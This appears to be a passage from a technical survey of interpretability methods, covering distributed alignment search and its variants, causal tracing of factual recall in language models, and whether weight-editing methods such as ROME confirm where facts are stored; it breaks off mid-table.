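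Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the learned subspaces could be split further. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace to look for the identity of one of the inputs. They did not find it in the equality network (IIA of about 50%), so the subspace held "same" or "different" and not the objects. They did find it in BERT, with an IIA of 97 to 98%, so the supposed entailment variable was a pair of word identities stored side by side. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a network could reach a perfect IIA whether it had already computed the relation or was still carrying the words needed to compute it.

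The three-number sum from the first section has the same difficulty. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without errors, then used DAS to look for different intermediate values in a 256-dimensional subspace at each of the model's 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the network holds the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the hypotheses for the other two partial sums, but it was never fully accurate. The hypothesis that the network holds the total scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not added anything. A subspace that carries all the information in the input will always pass the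 test for carrying the answer, so a high IIA is informative only alongside the scores of competing hypotheses at the same site.

For another comparison, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialised equality networks that answered at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a random layer that large contains some directions that happen to push the output the right way. Language models are large enough that such directions could raise the IIA in them too.

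### Boundless DAS and the price task

DAS leaves $k$ to the researcher. At a site with 1,024 dimensions, one would in principle have to train it 1,024 times. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. Each variable receives a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, $b_1$ and $b_2$. During training, the swap takes a fraction $m_i$ of coordinate $i$ from the source and the rest from the base:

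$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so $m_i$ is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. Because the edges are soft, gradient descent can move them. Training gradually shrinks $\beta$, which sharpens the edges, and the final evaluation rounds each $m_i$ to 0 or 1.

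Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, followed by an item's price, and the model had to answer yes only if the price was in the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task and searched seven layers for the algorithms' variables.

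| Variable the algorithm computes on the way | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits as a single interval | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first. Both beat the random rotation by more than 35 points, while the others beat it by 10 to 12. The best sites for the comparisons with the limits were around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price, and in later layers at the final token, where Alpaca produces its answer. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the dimensions.

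The transfer tests are better evidence than the IIA itself, because they reuse a rotation without refitting it. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 94%, and scored 95% when the limits changed to 2.51 and 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no", left the best IIA at 83%. In a randomly initialised model of the same architecture, Boundless DAS reached up to 69%, slightly more than the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. It could even find a direction that made that model answer "dog" or "give", but those rotations scored 0% in every transfer test.

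The table's 90% IIA for the lower limit is odd, because Alpaca solves only 85% of the problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that an intervention sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reaches by itself. That is possible, but it would mean the intervention does something the network did not do unaided.

The small subspaces in Alpaca are not typical of every task either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model. The learned subspaces took up 2,137 and 2,102 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, or about half. A carry is either 0 or 1 when two numbers are added, so subspaces this large probably contain much else.

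### Variants that search more or aim differently

Even with Boundless DAS, a researcher must choose a layer and token position and train a new rotation for each. *PLOT* (2026) narrows the search by pairing variables with sites according to the effects of interventions on them. It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to pick a token in each prompt and construct the subspace to swap. This network receives a description in words, such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on a base prompt ("Vienna is in") and a source prompt ("I love Paris"). In this example, it picks the end of "Vienna" and "Paris". If the swap works, the target model continues "Vienna is in" with "France".

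HyperDAS averaged 84.7 out of 100 with Llama-3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. The previous best method, a version of DAS trained on several such requirements at once, averaged 76.0 with a fixed token position. For one attribute, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as that method.

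Sun and colleagues worry that a method this flexible might insert information into the model rather than only locate it, and some of their results justify the concern. With three-token city names, HyperDAS took the attribute from the last token of the source name at least 95% of the time but wrote it into the second-last token of the base name. If the attribute has a location, the method should read from and write to the same one. A symmetric variant, which treats the two prompts alike, used the last token in both. It did slightly better on cities and physical objects but much worse on verbs, and its average fell to 76.9. The symmetric variant therefore keeps the gain over the older method on cities and objects, but on verbs the gain depends on letting the two locations differ.

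Bao and colleagues (2026) kept the swap from ordinary DAS but changed the training objective. Ordinary DAS trains the intervention to raise the probability of one answer, while their variant, CDAS, trains it to reproduce the source run's whole distribution over next tokens. Their reason is that objectives that maximise a probability tend to overfit when the learned intervention is used to steer a model's behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared CDAS with ordinary DAS as part of a wider objection to how researchers interpret learned effects.

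### When a part does more than the whole

The objection starts from published scores on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks that measures how strongly an intervention shifts the output from the base's answer towards the source's. DAS scores higher than any other method on the benchmark. It also scores higher than whole-state patching, by a median factor of 2.1 to 3.1 depending on model size. But whole-state patching copies everything the source run computed at the site, including whatever DAS copies, so Tanyel and Ayvaz ask where the extra effect comes from.

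Their answer uses a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the activation near the states in question. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the change in the state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, meaning how much the log odds of the source's answer over the base's rise per unit of movement along each coordinate. Then:

- whole-state patching changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$;
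- patching one direction $d$ changes it by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$;
- over any complete set of perpendicular directions, the individual effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$.

A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back.

For example, let $w = (2,-1)$ and $\Delta = (1,1)$. Patching the first coordinate alone has an effect of 2, and patching the second alone has an effect of −1. Patching both has an effect of 1, which is half the effect of patching the first alone.

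The first patch moves the state by (1, 0), which equals half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The (1, 1) part is in the direction of the change that the source input causes, and it contributes 0.5 to the effect. The (1, −1) part is in a direction in which the two runs do not differ, and it contributes 1.5. Three quarters of the effect therefore comes from a displacement that the change of input never produces, which is a problem for the interpretation that the first coordinate carries the variable and the second merely interferes. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, whenever patching the whole state has a positive effect, patching part of it can have a larger effect only through such a displacement.

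The first coordinate is not even the most effective choice. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

which is about 2.08 here, and the direction that achieves it lies midway between $w$ and $\Delta$. Cross-entropy drives DAS towards this maximum. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer approaches 1, so it rewards a direction for going beyond the probability that the network itself reached on the source input.

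### Changing only the objective

To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-direction DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They intervened on the output of the last layer at the final position. As in the Italy example, patching the whole state at this site has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this the total effect, $T$, and use it as the unit. They varied the training objective and kept the initial directions the same.

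With cross-entropy, the median effect in each model lay between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. The effect exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of task and model where a single direction could exceed it. With a squared error that penalises departures from $T$ in either direction, the effect ended a median of 3% away from $T$. CDAS also came close, with medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$. Since the networks, data and starting points were the same, the objective accounts for most of the excess.

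On prompts not used in training, DAS still exceeded $T$ in 223 of the 224 RAVEL cases where an excess was possible. A held-out test shows that a direction generalises, but a direction that exceeds $T$ can do so just as reliably on new prompts.

The geometry also predicted how large the excess could be before any training. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between $w$ and the average change in the state was 79.7°, at which the largest effect is about 3.3 times that of the whole state. The median error of the prediction was between 2 and 6% in each of thirteen models. The approximation was worse in the fourteenth, Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final scores with a nonlinear function.

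At earlier layers, a single site usually carries only part of the input's influence, so $T$ is no longer the right comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compared DAS with whole-state patching at the same site, for 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence part in six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect in 16,489 of them. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B was judging a film review that contained either "cherished" or "hated". At that verb in layer 10, whole-state patching moved the answer by 0.09 of $T$, and DAS moved it by 0.86. Holding the later layers' attention weights at their original values removed nearly all of the difference. Patching along the learned direction had increased the final position's attention to the verb, which copying the whole state did not do.

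At 4,300 of these sites, DAS had an effect even though whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of $T$. CDAS still left 3,720 such sites, because its target is also the source run's final output rather than the site's contribution to that output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each site's whole-state effect as the target of the squared error, the learned effect stayed close to the whole-state effect.

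### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Try it alone and together with one other part of the sentence, in case the site matters only in combination.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, credit the surplus to the choice of direction, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
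3. If whole-state patching has no reliable effect but the learned intervention does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned intervention with attention frozen. This check needs little compute, since it takes at most five runs of the model for each pair of inputs and no further training.

By this check, DAS's lead over whole-state patching in CausalGym is almost entirely surplus, so it does not show that DAS locates grammatical variables better than the simpler methods. Those methods also scored too low because the released code swapped base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After a correction, linear probes and differences between class averages came close to whole-state patching, and DAS stayed above it. The objection is weaker for another published result, a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B that scored 109.8%,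 where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz obtained 114.7% when they repeated the experiment, but with an interval from 85 to 137%, so the direction may not outscore whole-state patching.

Whole-state patching works as a reference only when the correct answer after the swap is the source's own answer, because copying the whole state should then produce it. This was true of all the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, but many tests of causal abstraction are different. In the worked equality example, swapping $B_1$ had to give "true" although the base and the source both gave "false". Copying the complete hidden layer would give the source's "false", so if the hypothesis is right, swapping part of the layer must score higher than copying all of it. The same applies to RAVEL whenever an attribute should stay unchanged. The 100% that DAS reached on hierarchical equality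 is therefore not an inflated score in this sense. Cross-entropy still rewards overshooting in such tests, but whole-state patching cannot measure the size of the overshoot.

The surplus often doesn't show up in IIA, which measures only which answer scores highest. At the last layer, DAS with cross-entropy had a median IIA of 96 to 100% in each model, against 93 to 97% for whole-state patching, even though its effect was typically about twice as large or more. DAS with squared error matched the size of the network's own effect best, but its IIA was only 86 to 94%. A researcher who chose between the two objectives by IIA would therefore pick cross-entropy, even though it produces too large an effect.

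## Causal tracing: locating where a model recalls a fact

Causal tracing is whole-state patching applied to factual recall. The researcher corrupts the input so that the model can no longer recall a fact, then restores the original internal states one site at a time and checks which ones bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and used it to argue that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores facts in the MLP blocks of its middle layers.

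### The three runs

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives the subject and the relation, and the model should supply the object. They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves the activations at every site.
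2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the vectors no longer identify the landmark. The words "is in downtown" stay intact.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites the activation at one layer and token position with its saved clean value. The remaining layers compute from a mixture of one clean state and many corrupted ones.

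Two differences in probability summarise the result. The total effect (TE) is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) of a site is the part of that damage which restoring the site repairs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

For the similar prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", Hase and colleagues report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.400, or 43% of the total.

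Indirect effects at different sites do not add up to the total effect. Most of the residual stream's content at each layer carries over from the layer before, so if restoring layer 15 recovers 0.400, restoring layer 16 at the same token will usually recover about as much. Restoring the residual stream after the last layer at the last position always recovers the total effect.

### The early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

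Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. On average, the correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they put the average total effect at 18.6 percentage points. The effects were concentrated in two regions:

| What they restored | Where | Average gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
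| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last position, around layer 32 | about 8 points |

The late site, at the last position, was expected because the model has to produce its answer there. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject's name. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at "Needle" it does not yet have access to the words "is in downtown". The state at that token, and the MLP computation that contributes to it, are therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect.

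The table gives single layers for the residual stream but windows of ten layers for the MLP and attention outputs. Each MLP block adds only a small vector to the stream, and restoring one block's output had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over many layers. They therefore restored ten consecutive outputs together, from four layers before the named layer to five after it, so for these outputs "layer 17" in the table means layers 13 to 22.

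A further experiment tested whether the MLP blocks at the early site are necessary for recall. Restoring a clean state at the last subject token also changes what the later MLP blocks at that token compute, so Meng and colleagues froze those blocks' outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the state at the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such difference. The middle MLP blocks therefore have to add something to a clean state from a low layer before it can restore the answer, and after that the answer no longer depends on them.

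Individual prompts vary a lot around the averages. When Meng and colleagues chose the best ten-layer window of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the answer's probability to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Restoring the best fixed location raised it to only 15.0%. Part of the gap must come from picking the highest of many noisy measurements, but some facts clearly don't fit the average pattern. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first of the name. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference.

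### From restoring an answer to storing a fact

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the last position. They drew on Geva and colleagues' 2021 observation that an MLP block can work like a lookup table, in which the first matrix detects a pattern (the key) and the second writes an associated vector (the value). Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any given fact.

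This proposal combines three things that a model might do with a fact. Storing means that the weights hold the association permanently, including while the model processes text about something else. Retrieving is a computation during a particular run that starts from the subject and produces its city. Passing on means carrying information from one layer or position to another without adding to it. Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so a conclusion about storage needs several premises:

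1. *The noise removes the subject's identity and otherwise leaves the model working normally.* If the noise also disrupts other processing, restoring a state may simply repair that disruption.
2. *The restored state carries something that later layers can turn into "Seattle".* The indirect effect measures this directly.
3. *What the state carries is the city.* A state that carried only the identity of the Space Needle would pass the same test, provided that a later layer looked up the city.
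4. *The MLP blocks at the site produced the city.* The freezing experiment shows that they add something the answer needs, but it need not be the city. The tokenizer splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le", and the blocks may be combining these pieces into a representation of one landmark, from which later attention heads retrieve the city.
5. *The weights of those blocks store the fact.* Causal tracing never changes a weight. Even if the blocks do produce the city, they may depend on earlier layers to prepare their input and on later ones to interpret their output, so the stored association could be spread over all of them.

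The early site is good evidence that something important for recall happens at the end of the subject's name, and the freezing experiment makes it reasonable to guess that the MLP blocks retrieve the fact. But the experiment doesn't establish the last three premises. Meng and colleagues recognised that storage needed its own test and went on to edit the weights. The next section covers the separate question of whether tracing predicts where such edits succeed.

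### Knowledge neurons

Building on the idea that MLP blocks store facts, Dai and colleagues had already hypothesised in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) that individual MLP neurons express particular facts. They used fill-in-the-blank queries such as "The capital of Ireland is". Their method scores a neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds at each step. It then keeps the neurons, usually two to five, that score highly across different prompts for the same fact.

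Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and the method localised grammar about as sharply as facts. Yet switching off the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The plural neuron also affected words that merely tend to occur with plural nouns, such as "scattered".

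Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", since a pattern that reliably produces "Seattle" after "Space Needle" could still be what the model uses to recall the fact. Their causal tracing results are harder to dismiss. They found no division between an early MLP site and a late attention site when they traced grammatical sentences, and the division was also missing for many individual facts.

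### Dependence on corruption, metric and window

Meng and colleagues checked some of their choices. Noise drawn from other distributions gave similar patterns with smaller effects, although noise with a third of the usual standard deviation did too little damage for the method to work. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the early site stayed at the last subject token, which ruled out that this token matters only because it is the last one with noise.

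Replacing the noise with a different kind of corruption changed the results much more. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted a prompt with noise or by substituting the other subject, then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with a substituted subject. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the window size.

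They suspect that noise puts the model into states that it never reaches on real text, which would violate the assumption that the rest of the model works normally. Their evidence comes from the attention heads in GPT-2 small that supply "Mary" in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean sentences, these heads give the missing name 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes the heads attend more to "John", but they otherwise work as before. Adding noise to the second "John" instead makes them attend almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21), and restoring the heads that normally direct them does not fully correct this.

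Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Substituting the numbers gave a sharper peak than noise did in addition and subtraction problems. The two methods may also measure different things. A substitution isolates what differs between the two prompts, whereas noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark. Some of the peak under noise could therefore come from the model recognising what kind of thing the subject is.

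The choice of metric affects which token appears to matter. Besides probability, Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference, meaning the score for the right answer minus the score for the answer to the other prompt. For each metric, they divided the total effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
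|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens matter more than the last one. When an answer's probability is near zero, a modest rise in its logit hardly changes that probability, so sites that each contribute a little look unimportant when measured by probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference and substituting another subject wherever a suitable one exists.

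They also compared restoring windows of neighbouring MLP blocks with restoring each block alone. If the blocks acted independently, the effect of restoring several together would equal the sum of their separate effects. The peak for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15. The blocks may do something together that none of them does alone, or restoring several may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the effect belongs to the window as a whole, and a window of ten covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers.

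### Dependence on wording

If tracing found the place where a model stores a fact, rephrasing the prompt should not move it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a paper presenting a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, tried several phrasings on GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Expected answer | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
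| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

These are single cases, and Benz and colleagues note that the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model. The cases contradict the claim that a fact has its own layer, but not the broader claim that the middle layers matter.

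The Space Needle prompts also exposed a confound, which is that a prompt can lead to the right answer partly through word associations that don't involve the subject. Benz and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model ended there. "Seattle" was already among the top ten by layer 3 in one prompt and layer 2 in the other, well before the layers that tracing had identified. This was probably due to a direct association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because "Seattle" no longer appeared early when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence.

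### Other architectures and other kinds of knowledge

Later studies have found the early site in models that differ considerably from GPT-2. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the strongest early effects in the MLP blocks at the last subject token in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Such models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every position can attend to the whole text. Any token of a name could therefore gather information about the rest, which makes the last token's special status surprising. LLaDA is the better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream's developers started from the weights of an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5, so Dream may have inherited the pattern.

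The peaks in both diffusion models were weaker and more spread out than those in ordinary models of similar size. Because noise damages some models more than others, Park and Jo divided each fact's indirect effect by its total effect before comparing models. The difference remained when they compared only facts that both models recalled with similar confidence.

The roles of MLP blocks and attention vary more between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found the early MLP pattern in most of the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token also had a large effect. But freezing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. Setting the attention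 outputs of five consecutive layers to zero sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top predictions, and Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The last token of a name receives information about the earlier tokens only through attention, so zeroing early attention would spoil recall even if attention only passed on the rest of the name and the MLP blocks did all the retrieving. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was secondary, and the MLP blocks were the main site.

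Tracing facts that change over time shows that the largest effect can be at a site the model does not need. In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct questions such as who was the US president in a given year, and added noise to the subject and the date separately. With noise on the subject, tracing found the usual early site in the MLP blocks of layers 4 to 8. With noise on the date, that site had almost no effect. Attention carried the date to the last position instead, most strongly in layers 10 to 15.

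Huang and colleagues cut this route at different depths to find out which part mattered. Cutting it in layers 9 to 15, where the tracing effect peaked, left the model's ability to match answers to dates intact, but cutting it in layers 2 to 8 reduced the score for that ability from 74 to 23. They made the cuts in a model whose facts they had already edited, so the result may not hold exactly for the original model. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the model needs the information where a trace peaks.

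General rules seem to involve more than one region. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a numerical example. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for numerical examples in layers 13 to 15. Three other models showed the same order. Wang and colleagues interpret this as one rule stored in different places for different forms. But a numerical example also requires a calculation, so the later peak could come from applying the rule rather than from a second stored copy.

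The same ambiguity affects a result for speech. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio to complete spoken prompts. They added noise to the part of the recording that contained the subject. Restoring states helped recover the answer both in the late layers of the audio encoder, which processes the sound, and in the language model. The effect was largest at the first word of the subject, whereas in text models it is usually largest at the last token. Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model encode facts jointly. However, the language model receives the recording only through the encoder, so restoring a late encoder state could bring the answer back even if the encoder only recognised the words.

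Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Researchers can therefore test whether a block's effect comes from a single expert. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) first restored whole blocks and then single experts. In Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the block's effect. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the selected expert had less effect than the others active in the same layer, and only the active pair together reproduced the block's effect. Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last position, where the model has to assemble the answer regardless of where it stores the fact, and they state that the effects they measured do not identify where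 knowledge is stored.

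## Whether editing a model confirms where its knowledge is located

Meng and colleagues tested their storage claim by changing the model's weights. If the middle MLP blocks store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, rewriting it there should change the model's answers about the Space Needle and leave its other answers unchanged. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit. Many also take a successful edit as evidence that the knowledge was stored where they edited. This inference needs the further premise that edits elsewhere fail or at least work less well.

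### The ROME edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues devised, changes one matrix $W$, the second matrix of a single MLP block. It treats $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$, the block's internal activations at the last subject token, into a value $Wk$, the block's output. To make the subject's key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, ROME replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

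The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so the change has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, and its inverse keeps the change in the outputs for those keys small.

Suppose $W$ and $C$ are both the 2×2 identity matrix, with $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. After the edit, $k_*$ gives (0, 1), and the unrelated key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with $k_*$, now gives (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), a shift 60% as large as the one for $k_*$. An edit to one subject can change the outputs for similar subjects in this way.

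A very small denominator can also cause problems, because it makes the update enormous. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China" as a single token. The denominator and the size of the update were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold.

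Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ by averaging the activations for the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text. They use gradient descent to find $v_*$, a block output that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Because this search optimises the model's final answer, it can succeed at any layer where a vector can make the later layers produce "Paris", whether or not that layer ever stored "Seattle".

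To score edits, they built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. A good edit makes the false object more probable than the true one, does the same for rephrased prompts, and leaves neighbouring facts (other landmarks in Seattle, say) alone. On GPT-2 XL the success rates were:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
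| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues varied where ROME edits the model. It worked best at the last subject token, and it generalised best to rephrased prompts at layer 18. This site is close to the peak from causal tracing, and they presented this as confirmation of where the knowledge is located. Their later method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers in the same region.

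However, both peaks are averages over many facts. They could coincide even if the layer that tracing identifies for a given fact were unrelated to the layer where editing that fact works best.

### Edit success and tracing, fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to individual facts worked better at layers with a larger tracing effect. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly, and edited each one at nine layers ranging from the model's first to its last. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in this model.

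Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new object}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new object})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new object})}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98 gains 0.96 of a possible 0.98, so it scores 98%. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rephrased prompts, and the neighbourhood score is 1 when the probabilities for similar subjects do not change. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs, measured at the token where that share is largest.

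At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression on layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, and tracing had only about five percentage points left to explain. The paraphrase score is a better test because it varies more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of its variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. That is more than the 0.1 points tracing added for the rewrite score, but still very little of the 72% that layer left unexplained.

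The result also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They considered whether every layer might hold part of each fact. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added 0.2 points.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

The goal in tracing is to recover the true answer from a noisy input, while an ordinary edit promotes a false answer on a clean input. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch might hide a real relationship, so they designed four other editing problems, of which Fact Forcing is the closest to tracing. They ran all five problems with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five layers. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

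| Editing problem | What the edit does | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Raises "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
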